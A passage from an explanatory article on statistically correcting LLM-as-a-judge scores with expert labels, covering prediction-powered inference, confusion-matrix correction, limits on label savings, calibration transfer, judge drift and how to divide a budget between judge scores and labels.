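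*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by the number that minimizes the variance. For A the best multiplier is about 0.44, close to the 45-point difference between the two acceptance rates in step 3. If the judge is useless, the multiplier is near zero and the estimate is close to the experts' average. When no ready-made predictor exists, Zrnic and Candès (*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) train one on the labelled cases using folds. They find this consistently more powerful than setting aside some of the labels for training.

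*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for LLM judges. In large samples, the five-step estimator has the lowest variance that any regular estimator can achieve from this kind of data, provided that *f* converges to the true average label for each score. The tuned method in *PPI++* has the same large-sample variance when scores and labels are yes-or-no. Its variance may be higher with a rating scale, because a single multiplier can only fit a straight-line relationship between scores and average labels.

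Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, used 10% of the human votes as labels, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals from raw judge verdicts contained the true win rate almost always in one case and never in three others, depending on the judge and the pairing. The intervals from the tuned and calibrated methods contained it close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

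These intervals are valid, but using the judges probably did little to reduce the number of votes needed. Each split had only 41 to 49 votes, and the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from that many votes alone. The judges predicted people's preferences poorly, and fitting a calibration to so few votes adds noise.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan provide the most detailed test of the full method on complete answers from several configurations. Their *Causal Judge Evaluation* used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations:

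- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, which served as the base
- the same model and prompt run again with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a deliberately unhelpful configuration

The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer. GPT-5, which supplied the better labels, also scored every answer from 0 to 100, so the researchers could hide most of its scores and check their estimates against the full set. They compared 13 estimators, using between 500 and about 5,000 prompts and revealing between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 scores. They repeated each combination 50 times. The table gives averages over these settings. The first and last rows leave out the unhelpful configuration, for which the calibration failed.

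| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated on score | Calibrated on score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a configuration's average (0–1 scale) | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Pairs of configurations in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| 95% intervals that contain the true average | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |

Calibration cut the typical error in the estimates of each configuration's quality by about 70%, but it improved the ordering much less. The judge scored all the configurations too generously, and for most pairs the errors were similar enough to cancel. Calibrating on the score alone improved the ordering by less than one percentage point, and adding length improved it by a further 2.6 points. Some of the ten pairs are weak tests of any method, because four include the unhelpful configuration, which raw scores should easily place last, and one compares a model with itself.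 A team that only wanted to know which configuration was best could have used the raw scores and usually been right, but it would have had no valid interval for the uncertainty.

The 95% coverage also depends on how the team computes the interval. Intervals that treat the fitted curve as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve with one fold missing each time, and adding the resulting variation, raised this to between 70% and 89%. Only the full procedure, which adds the mean residual from held-out folds and uses a *bootstrap*, came close to 95%. The bootstrap redraws the prompts at random with replacement (here, 2,000 times), refits the curve each time and measures how much the estimates vary. With 1,000 prompts and 5% of the GPT-5 scores, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance, so more judge scores would hardly have helped.

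Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid generating new answers for each configuration, using methods that give more weight to the base configuration's logged answers that another configuration would have been likely to produce. Even with stabilised weights, this approach ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Two configurations seldom produce the same long answer, so the logs contain few answers typical of the other configuration. The available estimates of each answer's likelihood were also unreliable. Combining the logs with new answers did no better than using the new answers alone (94.1% against 94.4%). Generating answers is cheap compared with labelling them, so a team should normally run every configuration on the same prompts.

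Scoring all 25,000 answers with GPT-5 cost $55.00, while the calibrated method cost $4.05, about a fourteenth as much. Of that $4.05, $3.50 was for the judge's scores on every answer and $0.55 was for GPT-5's scores on about 250 answers, 5% of those from the base configuration. With all the prompts and this 5% sample, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly, better than its average over all settings. These figures exclude the cost of checking whether the calibration still holds for each configuration, which the researchers expect to add 10% to 20% at first.

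The experiment used GPT-5's scores as the standard throughout, rather than human judgments or long-run outcomes. It shows that a small sample of a stronger model's scores can correct a weaker model's. The two models come from the same company and may well share biases that users don't, which calibration would preserve. A team that replaced GPT-5 with experts could use the same formulas, but its judge model's scores might explain less of the variation in the experts' verdicts.

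*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyses 480 labelled answers from the base configuration in the project's public demonstration data, not the full benchmark, and finds that the judge agreed only weakly with GPT-5. The correlation between their scores was 0.39. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, which left little variation to calibrate. Its scores, used directly as predictions of GPT-5's, were slightly less accurate than predicting the same average for every answer.

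Sood concludes that such a judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring them, and proposes calibrating the difference between two scores to estimate how often one configuration beats another. When the judge gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 preferred the higher-scoring one 73.6% of the time, although most of those pairs were answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, GPT-5 agreed with the judge in 22 of 26 comparisons (85%). It agreed in all 18 that involved the unhelpful configuration, but in only 4 of the other 8. Eight comparisons are too few to show much, but they give little reason to trust the judge's comparisons between two reasonable configurations.

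### Confusion-matrix correction

The five-step method asks how often experts accept a conversation that the judge has passed. The same 200 reviews can also show how often the judge passes a conversation that experts accept. A table of a judge's right and wrong verdicts for each true label is a *confusion matrix*, and it gives two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of accepted conversations that the judge passes, here 104 of 112, or 93%. *Specificity* is the share of rejected conversations that it fails, here 32 of 88, or 36%. If θ is the true acceptance rate, then:

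pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this is (0.80 + 0.364 − 1) / (0.929 + 0.364 − 1), which is again 0.56. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both rates.

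The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the other figures. For A, J is 0.29 and the standard error is 0.091, nearly three times that of the five-step estimate from the same reviews. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a J below 0.2 for both judges tested on answers to biology questions by the model Gemma 3 12B. The corrected intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

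When the judge has scored a very large number of cases and the labelled cases are a random sample of them, the standard error of confusion-matrix correction is 1/ρ times that of the five-step estimate, so the correction beats the experts' average alone only if ρ² is above one half. If half of the answers are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough for the correction to beat the votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of instructions for chatbots, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

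Landesberg and Narayan compared the two kinds of correction on 9,999 pairs of answers, with the same judge and the same number of labels. Both gave intervals with about the right coverage, but those from the confusion matrix were nine times as wide. That gap is surprisingly large, because J averaged 0.41 and the formulas suggest a ratio of about two and a half for a yes-or-no judge of that quality. The five-step method used the judge's full score, which may explain some of the excess.

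Confusion-matrix correction does better than the five-step method when the labelled cases contain a different share of good answers from the cases the team wants to evaluate. This often happens when a team reuses reviews it collected to study failures. Suppose experts accepted only 60 of 200 conversations in such a set, while A's judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity. Experts would accept 38% of the conversations the judge passed and 8% of those it failed, because bad conversations make up more of both groups. The five-step method would then turn A's 80% pass rate into an estimate of 32%. The confusion matrix would still give 56%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many good conversations the set contains.

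Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage in an experiment where about 51% of the cases they wanted to evaluate were positive. Their own method's estimate was 14 points too low when they calibrated on a set with 30% positives, and 14 points too high with 70%. The confusion-matrix method's average error stayed below one point. When the calibration set had the same share of positives as the evaluation set, their own method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032.

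A random sample from the conversations under evaluation avoids this problem, so the five-step method is the better choice for a company that can draw one. The confusion matrix is useful when the only labels come from another set of conversations. It then depends on the judge's error rates for good answers and for bad answers each being the same in both sets. This can also fail, for instance if the failures in the older set were more obvious than the current ones.

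### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

A better judge reduces the number of expert labels needed, but only up to a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores and labels, no unbiased estimator can get more precision from *m* randomly chosen labels than *m* / (1 − ρ²) labels would give alone. Here ρ² is the share of the variance in the labels that the judge's scores explain, and the limit holds however many cases the judge scores. For configuration A the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.13), or 1.15, which is why 200 reviews gave the same precision as 230 used alone. For each label to give as much precision as ten, ρ² would have to be 0.9.

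They then asked how large ρ² can be when the system under test is at least as capable as its judge, meaning that the judge agrees with the true label no more often than the system succeeds. If the judge also agrees with the true label in at least 50% of cases, ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the judge can at best double the value of each label. By the result above, confusion-matrix correction can't beat the labels alone in this situation either.

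For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge misjudges 100 of the 1,000, so the success rate and the agreement rate are both 90%. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones, half of its fails are correct, and each true label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, each true label is worth 1.25. A judge can also have high agreement and save no labels. If it passes 95% of answers at random and the system is right 95% of the time, it agrees with the true label on 90.5% of cases.

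In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the factor was usually well below two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and stayed below two for all six chatbots judged by GPT-4 on MT-Bench. It exceeded two when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B when the judge reported probabilities instead of a single answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to newer ones whenever its condition holds.

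The condition often fails for tasks that are easier to check than to do. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. For configuration A, the judge agrees with the experts on 68% of conversations and A succeeds on 56%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. The judge still saves few labels, because removing that limit doesn't guarantee a saving. Choosing which cases to label can also help a little, since the theorem assumes that every case is equally likely to be selected.

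The fourteenfold saving in Causal Judge Evaluation doesn't contradict the theorem. Much of the saving comes from using a baseline in which GPT-5 scores every answer, though a smaller random sample would do for most purposes. For the same $4.05, a team could have skipped the judge and bought GPT-5's scores for about 370 random answers from each configuration. If the scores varied as much as in Sood's data, each average would have a standard error of about 0.012. By the variance formula, calibrating the judge on 250 labels with a correlation of 0.39 gives a standard error of about 0.013 for the base configuration. When the better label costs only 16 times as much as a judge score, buying more of the better labels is a serious alternative to calibrating a judge. At the support company, an expert label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge score, so judge scores are almost free by comparison.

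The rest of the saving comes from using the base configuration's 250 labels for all five configurations. An error in the shared calibration curve affects all five in much the same way, so it largely cancels when the team compares them, which helps explain why the ordering was accurate. The theorem does not limit this kind of saving, because an estimate for a configuration without its own labels is unbiased only if the base configuration's calibration is also right for that configuration.

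## Checking the correction when the system or its users change

The calibration in the worked example came from configuration A's conversations. The company would save $2,000 if it could convert B's judge scores with the same acceptance rates instead of paying experts to review 200 of B's conversations. That works only if the calibration *transfers* to B, meaning that its predictions are still correct on average there. (Papers usually call this property transport.)

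Transferring a calibration from A to B can fail even when both configurations answer the same customers' questions. A's calibration records how often experts accept a reply that A wrote and the judge passed. If A makes long, confident promises that the judge overrates, each pass needs a large downward correction. That correction is too large for B if B writes short, plain replies that the judge rates about right. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this from an ordinary shift in the data, because the questions can be identical while the answers change and the judge's bias changes with them.

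The calibration from A can also be wrong for B simply because B is better. Suppose the judge treats both configurations alike, passing 93% of the conversations that experts would accept and 64% of those they would reject. Experts would then accept 73% of the conversations it passes from B, compared with 65% from A, because B produces fewer bad ones. A's calibration would put B's overall acceptance rate at 57%, when the true rate is 65%. A weak judge's calibration pulls the estimate for every new configuration towards the acceptance rate of the one that supplied the labels, so it tends to understate improvements.

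### The error equals the mean residual

As in the five-step method, B's average label equals the average prediction plus the mean residual:

average *Y* = average *f*(*S*) + average [*Y* − *f*(*S*)]

An estimate based on scores alone includes only the first term on the right, so its error is exactly the mean residual.

Suppose a fresh sample shows that experts accept 80% of the conversations the judge passes from B and 20% of those it fails:

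| | Share of B's conversations | A's calibration predicts | Experts accept | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75% | 65% | 80% | +0.15 |
| Judge fails | 25% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 54% | 65% | +0.11 |

The calibration puts B at 54% and A at 56%, so the company would ship A. Adding B's mean residual of 0.11 reverses the ranking.

To measure that residual, the company has experts label an audit sample of B's conversations. It then divides the mean residual by its standard error, *s*/√*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals (about 0.4 here) and *m* is the number of labels. A result beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

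| Labels from B | Cost | Standard error | Chance of detecting the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 | 0.057 | 50% |
| 100 | $1,000 | 0.041 | 79% |
| 200 | $2,000 | 0.029 | 98% |

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per configuration. With 50, the company would miss an 11-point error half the time and ship the wrong configuration. Testing several configurations at once requires a stricter threshold for each to keep false alarms rare. At the threshold Landesberg and Narayan used for four configurations, 50 labels would detect B's residual only about 30% of the time.

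The table also treats A's calibration as exact, although it was estimated from 200 labels and its prediction for B has a standard error of about 3 points. The company can ignore this uncertainty if it only wants to know whether this calibration is wrong for B. If it wants to know whether the judge's scores mean something different on B than on A, it has to include the uncertainty, which lowers the chance of detection with 200 labels to about 74%.

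### Configurations that failed

In Causal Judge Evaluation, Landesberg and Narayan found that the base configuration's calibration passed the test on the repeat run, the modified prompt and the larger Llama model. It failed on the deliberately unhelpful configuration, where the mean residual was −0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. That configuration's corrected average was about 0.48, far below the others at roughly 0.75, so it still ranked last. The three passes are fairly weak evidence that the calibration transfers in general, because all three configurations used models from the same family.

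The researchers ran a second experiment on 257 programming problems and used unit tests as the better labels. GPT-4o mini acted as judge and estimated the chance that each program would pass. The researchers calibrated the judge on programs by GPT-4o, 87.4% of which passed. The calibration still held for programs that GPT-4o wrote with two other prompts, but it failed for GPT-4o mini's own programs and for deliberately buggy ones. The calibrated judge gave GPT-4o mini's programs an average chance of about 87%, the same as GPT-4o's, but only 80.9% passed (mean residual −0.065). It gave the buggy programs about 84%, but only 56% passed (−0.280). Many of the buggy programs had scores so low that the calibration data included few like them.

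Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to self-judging and advise against using a model as its own judge without an audit. Self-preference is one possible cause, but a model that writes a bug because it misunderstands the problem may also miss the bug for the same reason. To separate the two, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts as self-preference only how much more a judge favours its own bad answers than similarly bad answers from an equally capable model. The programming experiment did not include this comparison. Using a stronger judge may not help either, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds, across 20 models, that more capable models are often no less biased for or against their own output.

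### New versions of the same product

Teams more often compare a new version with the last one than with a deliberately bad one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) examined 35 public coding-agent submissions on 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, using the projects' tests as the better label. On the same problems, all three judges in the main analysis accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. The tests may have wrongly rejected some valid fixes, and people have not yet reviewed these cases.

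Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The judges' raw pass rates missed the true difference by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's pass rate with the old version's sensitivity and specificity, the average error rose to 19.5 points. Part of the reason is that this correction divides by Youden's *J*, which magnifies bias as well as sampling noise. If a change in the judge's error rates shifts the new version's pass rate by δ, the corrected estimate is wrong by:

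δ / *J*

Here *J* is the value for the old version. The support company's judge has a *J* of 0.29, so a shift of 3 points becomes an error of about 10 points.

One upgrade of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of problems solved by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to 4.4), but scores from the judge GPT-6 Sol showed a gain of 9.6 points (interval 3.2 to 16.0). In separate customer-service tasks, one judge reversed the order of two agents that were nine points apart because it penalised a procedural habit that did not count in the official scoring. These results were unusual. The judges' overall ranking of the 35 submissions was broadly right, and none of the 20 pairs produced a statistically significant reversal.

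Fiedler reports a worse outcome from sharing one calibration between two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Separate calibrations correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. A preliminary check would have shown a reason not to share, because the judge's *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the same check showed no significant difference in *J*. The two models were almost equally accurate on those questions, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

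### What a pass leaves open

A test can find no significant residual even when the residual isn't zero. A's apparent lead over B is only about 2 points, so a residual of that size could erase it. To rule one out, the company would need an interval of about ±2 points around a residual near zero, which takes roughly 2,000 labels (*s* would be about 0.46 in that case). It should therefore check whether any value in the interval would change the decision, rather than just record that the test passed. Retention forecasts are hard to check for the same reason. Specialists at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that platforms run too few long experiments for their checks to have much power.

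Errors can also cancel between groups. Suppose B's mean residual is +0.10 in conversations about refunds and −0.10 in conversations about technical faults, and each type makes up half of all conversations. The overall mean is zero, so B passes. If a faulty software update then raises the share of technical conversations to 80%, the calibrated estimate will be 6 points too high, although neither the judge nor the assistant has changed.

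Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual separately for subgroups and for each tenth of the score range. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each known bias as a calibration error on a group of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family, and corrects many groups at once. A small audit can't check many groups by itself, because if the company divides 200 labels among ten groups, each group's mean residual has a standard error of about 9 points.

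Rare, serious failures hardly affect an average. If one conversation in 500 gives a customer dangerous advice, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. A sample with none shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. The company needs to search for these cases separately, and should not add the ones it finds to the random sample.

### Drift

A calibration that passes one check can fail a later one. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for cases where a fixed judge comes to agree less with people as users, company policies or the mix of cases change. For example, a new refund policy can make a previously correct answer wrong. Sigerson and colleagues add that a platform's new users may respond differently from those in the original experiment.

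Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix uses a weekly human review of recommendation explanations to look for drift. The sample deliberately over-represents newer titles, where drift is most likely. Each week the team measures how well the judge and each human rater agree with the raters' majority verdict. If the judge's agreement falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, the team retunes the judge, reviews the new criteria by hand and keeps the old ones in case it needs to restore them. The rule sensibly avoids holding the judge to a standard that people can't meet. But greater disagreement among the raters also lowers the threshold, so a confusing new type of case could hide a real decline in the judge's performance.

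The judge may also change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that selected the top 30% of proposals. The prompts and threshold stayed the same, but 59% of the selection changed, and the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score.

A supplier may update a judge without telling its customers, so a falling score could mean either a worse product or a harsher judge. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes these causes with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores a few anchors at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

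Continuous monitoring needs a statistical test that allows for repeated checks. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if a team runs it once, but far more often if the team repeats it after every new observation. In *Who Drifted*, repeating the test this way, which is common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. Yitao Li instead raises an alarm when a running total crosses a line, and the chance of this ever happening by luck stays within a fixed limit, however often someone checks. Monitoring each topic separately also mattered, because a monitor that pooled all topics missed a mild decline confined to one topic at every budget.

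Jiapeng Li points out that because the answers in an anchor set never change, they can't reveal errors that arise from a new version's style of answer. The support company therefore needs both an anchor set to check the judge and a fresh audit sample to check the calibration on current conversations.

### When teams target the calibrated number

Teams can also invalidate a calibration by trying to raise the number it produces. In the workshop's example, a team sends notifications every seven days to lift day-7 activity. Suppose that in past experiments each extra point of day-7 activity brought half a point of day-60 activity. If the notifications raise day-7 activity by 6 points, the calibration forecasts a 3-point gain on day 60. But if customers just open the app and close it, the true gain may be zero.

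The company could not detect this error from the first week's data. It would have to keep a random control group without the notifications until day 60 and compare the forecast gain with the actual one. With about 40% of customers active, it would need roughly 4,200 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 percentage points. Conversion rules can also go out of date without any such targeting. Sigerson and colleagues give the example that rules learned from old notification tests become less accurate as the notifications change.

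If engineers rewrite a prompt many times and keep whatever raises an LLM judge's calibrated score, some edits will improve the replies and others will add features that the judge overrates. An audit done before the rewriting can't detect the second kind. Experts need to label a new random sample of conversations from the final configuration, excluding any the engineers used while editing.

### After a failed audit

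The company can recalibrate with labels from the new configuration. With 200 expert verdicts from B, the five-step method estimates its acceptance rate at 65%, with a standard error of about 3 points. A quicker repair is to keep A's calibration and add B's mean residual to the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan prefer recalibration because the quicker repair corrects only the average. Correcting the average is enough for choosing between A and B, but not for a rule that acts on single conversations. Adding 11 points to every prediction would give acceptance rates of 76% for conversations the judge passes and 31% for those it fails, when the true rates are 80% and 20%.

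If only the judge has changed, the company usually doesn't need new expert labels. It can run the new judge on conversations experts already reviewed and refit the calibration, as long as those conversations still represent current ones.

The company can also drop the judge and rely on the experts alone, which often loses little precision. In Jiapeng Li's coding comparisons, with 80 labelled problems, using the judge made the interval for the difference between two versions only 5% narrower. Li recommends collecting the better label for both versions' current answers to the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty largely cancel.

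If better labels would arrive too late for the decision, the remaining option is to withhold the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan would still report a ranking where the error is too small to change it, so they would rank the unhelpful configuration but not report its average quality from the judge's scores. A's two-point lead over B is too small to support even a ranking, since the error is five times as large. If a check fails, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim and warns against trying other estimators until one gives a favourable answer.

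## What better labels cost and how many to buy

Expert labels cost the company money, but they also take time, and a slow test can keep others from running. Suppose the company handles 1,000 conversations a day, and an answer that experts would accept is worth $5 more to it than one they would reject. B's 9-point lead is then worth $450 a day. A test that splits customers evenly between A and B gives up half of that, $225, every day it runs, so a 60-day wait for retention costs $13,500. The 800 expert reviews cost $8,000 and, if they take a week, about $1,600 in delay. (The company can't know these figures in advance because they depend on the gap it is trying to measure. If the gap turns out to be small, the delay was cheap.)

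Slow labels also use up traffic. A retention test that can detect a two-point difference needs 19,000 customers, so with 300 new ones a day the company could finish fewer than six a year, unless it ran several tests on the same customers. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. However, at least seven platforms have run single-feature tests for three months or more, and Airbnb's pricing tests typically take four months.

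### Noisy labels and biased ones

A cheap, biased score can be a better purchase than an accurate but noisy label if the company can afford only a few of the latter. Statisticians compare the two by their *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a cheap score has no noise but misstates the difference between A and B by 0.03. Its mean squared error is 0.0009 however many conversations it covers. Expert verdicts are unbiased here but have a standard deviation of 0.5, so with *n* conversations from each configuration the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.5²/*n*, or 0.5/*n*. This falls below 0.0009 only when *n* exceeds about 556, which would cost the company more than $11,000. The judge in the invented example has a much larger net bias of 0.14, so 26 expert verdicts per configuration are enough to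 achieve a lower mean squared error.

Mean squared error measures how far off the estimated gap is, but a company choosing between A and B mainly needs to know which is better. The cheap score is reliable for this only when the true gap is large. If the gap is 9 points, a bias of 3 points can't reverse it, so choosing by the cheap score is always right. If the gap is 2 points and the 3-point bias favors the worse configuration, choosing by the cheap score is always wrong, while choosing by 556 verdicts per configuration is right about 75% of the time.

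### Why larger experiments favour noisier metrics

Enrolling more users reduces noise and leaves bias alone, so the best metric for a small experiment may be a poor one for a large experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, express this in a formula. They treat each experiment as a draw from a population of similar experiments, and define the quality of a short-run metric as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-run effect:

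quality = *r* / √(1 + *noise*/*spread*)

Here *r* is the alignment, the correlation across experiments between the metric's true effects and the true long-run effects. *Spread* is the variance of the metric's true effects across experiments, and *noise* is the sampling variance of its measured effect in this experiment. Ten times as many users reduces the noise to a tenth. The figures below are invented.

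| | Alignment | Noise/spread with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Clicks are the better guide up to about 1.6 million users. Beyond that, adding users barely makes clicks more accurate, because almost all of their remaining error is misalignment with the true objective.

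Tripuraneni and colleagues then look for the weighted average of several metrics that has the highest quality. Investors use the same calculation to balance return against risk, and it avoids large weights on two metrics that move together. They estimate the variances and correlations of the true effects from past experiments, using a statistical model that removes the chance errors metrics share within an experiment. The weights for a new experiment depend on its size, so a team can set them before it starts.

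They tested this on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, with three short-run metrics. They scored each metric by counting the tests in which it and the long-run outcome were both significant in the same direction, subtracting those in which they pointed in opposite directions, and scaling the result. The most sensitive metric was significant in 37% of tests but scored 0.22, while the least sensitive was significant in 6% and scored 0.61. The size-dependent average was significant in 18% and scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 for an average with fixed weights.

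That gain over fixed weights is modest, and all of these metrics are weak guides to a single experiment. If effects are normally distributed around zero, which roughly fits this data, a metric of quality *q* has the right sign with probability ½ + arcsin(*q*)/π. The size-dependent average has a quality of 0.30, which implies that it has the right sign about 60% of the time. Many of the effects it gets wrong are presumably too small to matter much.

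The method assumes that the long-run outcome isn't available when the team has to decide. Often it is available but too noisy to use alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, deals with this case, where the "north star" is the metric the company really wants to move. He combines its measured effect *Y* with the measured effect *P* on a more sensitive metric:

blend = *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*

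A team launches the change if the blend is significantly above zero. Chou chooses the *a* that maximizes the expected true gain in the north star from these launches. The best *a* rises as the two metrics become more aligned and falls towards zero as the experiment grows.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment groups, using plays as the north star metric and clicks as the sensitive one. About 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best blend was clicks alone. At the median size of 5 million, plays got 48% of the weight, and at 25 million about 90%. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size in the data. This was nearly inevitable in the model, since either metric alone is a possible blend. Netflix withheld the scale of the gain, so outsiders can't judge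 whether it justifies the extra complexity.

Relying on the sensitive metric alone becomes riskier in larger experiments. In Chou's simulations of changes with no true effect on the north star, 5% were wrongly launched at any experiment size when decisions were based on the north star. Basing decisions on the sensitive metric led to more wrong launches, and the error rate rose with the number of users unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned. This is because larger experiments are better at detecting real effects on the sensitive metric, even when the change has no effect on the north star.

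The quality of the sensitive metric also affects how many experiments a team should run. The expected gain from an experiment grows with its size, but the gain per user shrinks, so Chou finds that a team should put spare users into a new test once its existing tests have enough power. (This may not hold if the launch threshold is stricter than a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.008.) A team with a better-aligned, more sensitive metric needs fewer users per test to reach adequate power, so it should run more, smaller tests. This argument, like the similar one for Netflix's two-week tests, assumes that the next idea is as promising as the last.

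### Dividing a budget between scores and labels

A company that corrects a judge with expert labels has to divide its budget between the two. Suppose it scores *n* conversations at a price of *c*(S) each and has experts label *m* of them at *c*(Y) each. The variance of the corrected estimate has one part that shrinks with more scores and another that shrinks with more labels:

variance = *V*(S)/*n* + *V*(Y)/*m*

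One more score reduces the variance by about *V*(S)/*n*² and one more label by about *V*(Y)/*m*². If either gave a larger reduction per dollar, the company could improve the estimate by moving money to it. At the best split the two are equal:

*V*(S) / (*c*(S) × *n*²) = *V*(Y) / (*c*(Y) × *m*²)

Rearranging gives the share of scored cases to label:

*m*/*n* = √[(*c*(S)/*c*(Y)) × (*V*(Y)/*V*(S))]

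Landesberg and Narayan call this the square-root law. If labels become four times as expensive, the best share to label falls by half, not by three quarters. (The share can't exceed 100%, since the labelled cases are a subset of the scored ones.)

They apply it to a setting in their own benchmark with 1,000 scored prompts and 50 labels from the stronger model (5%). A judge score cost 0.064 times as much as a label, and uncertainty about the calibration made up about 90% of the variance. The ratio *V*(Y)/*V*(S) is therefore (0.90 × 50)/(0.10 × 1,000), or 0.45, and the best share is √(0.064 × 0.45), or about 17%.

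For the same money, Landesberg and Narayan could have scored about 490 prompts and labelled 83 of them. By their variance formula, this would have reduced the standard error by about 13%, so labelling less than a third of the ideal share did fairly little harm. They defend the 5% share as saving money in exchange for some precision, but the law compares ways of spending the same amount, so that defence holds only if they needed all 1,000 scores anyway.

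They also give a simple check that doesn't require solving for the best split. At the optimum, the labels' share of the spending equals their share of the variance. In the benchmark, labels took 44% of the spending but accounted for 90% of the variance, so more of the budget should have gone to labels. When one set of labels calibrates several configurations, the best share rises with the square root of the number of configurations. With five, it would be about 38% instead of 17%, if the calibration transfers to all of them.

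For configuration A, the judge's pass or fail explains 13% of the variance in the experts' verdicts. *V*(S) is therefore 0.13 times that variance and *V*(Y) is 0.87 times it. A score costs a thousandth as much as a label, so:

*m*/*n* = √(0.001 × 0.87/0.13) ≈ 0.08

With $2,000, the company would have the judge score about 2,400 of A's conversations for $24 and have experts review 198 of them. The standard error would be 0.033, compared with 0.035 if the company spent the whole $2,000 on 200 expert verdicts. Scoring all 10,000 conversations and having experts review 190 would give 0.034, so the exact share of scored conversations that experts review hardly matters here. A better judge would reduce the error more. If its scores explained half of the variance in expert verdicts, the best share would be about 3% and the standard error would be 0.026.

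A company may also have several judges to choose from. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) simulates judges whose prices differ and whose noise varies from case to case. Estimating the noise during the evaluation and using those estimates to allocate the budget gave smaller errors than dividing it equally, though the simulated judges were all unbiased.

### Which cases to label

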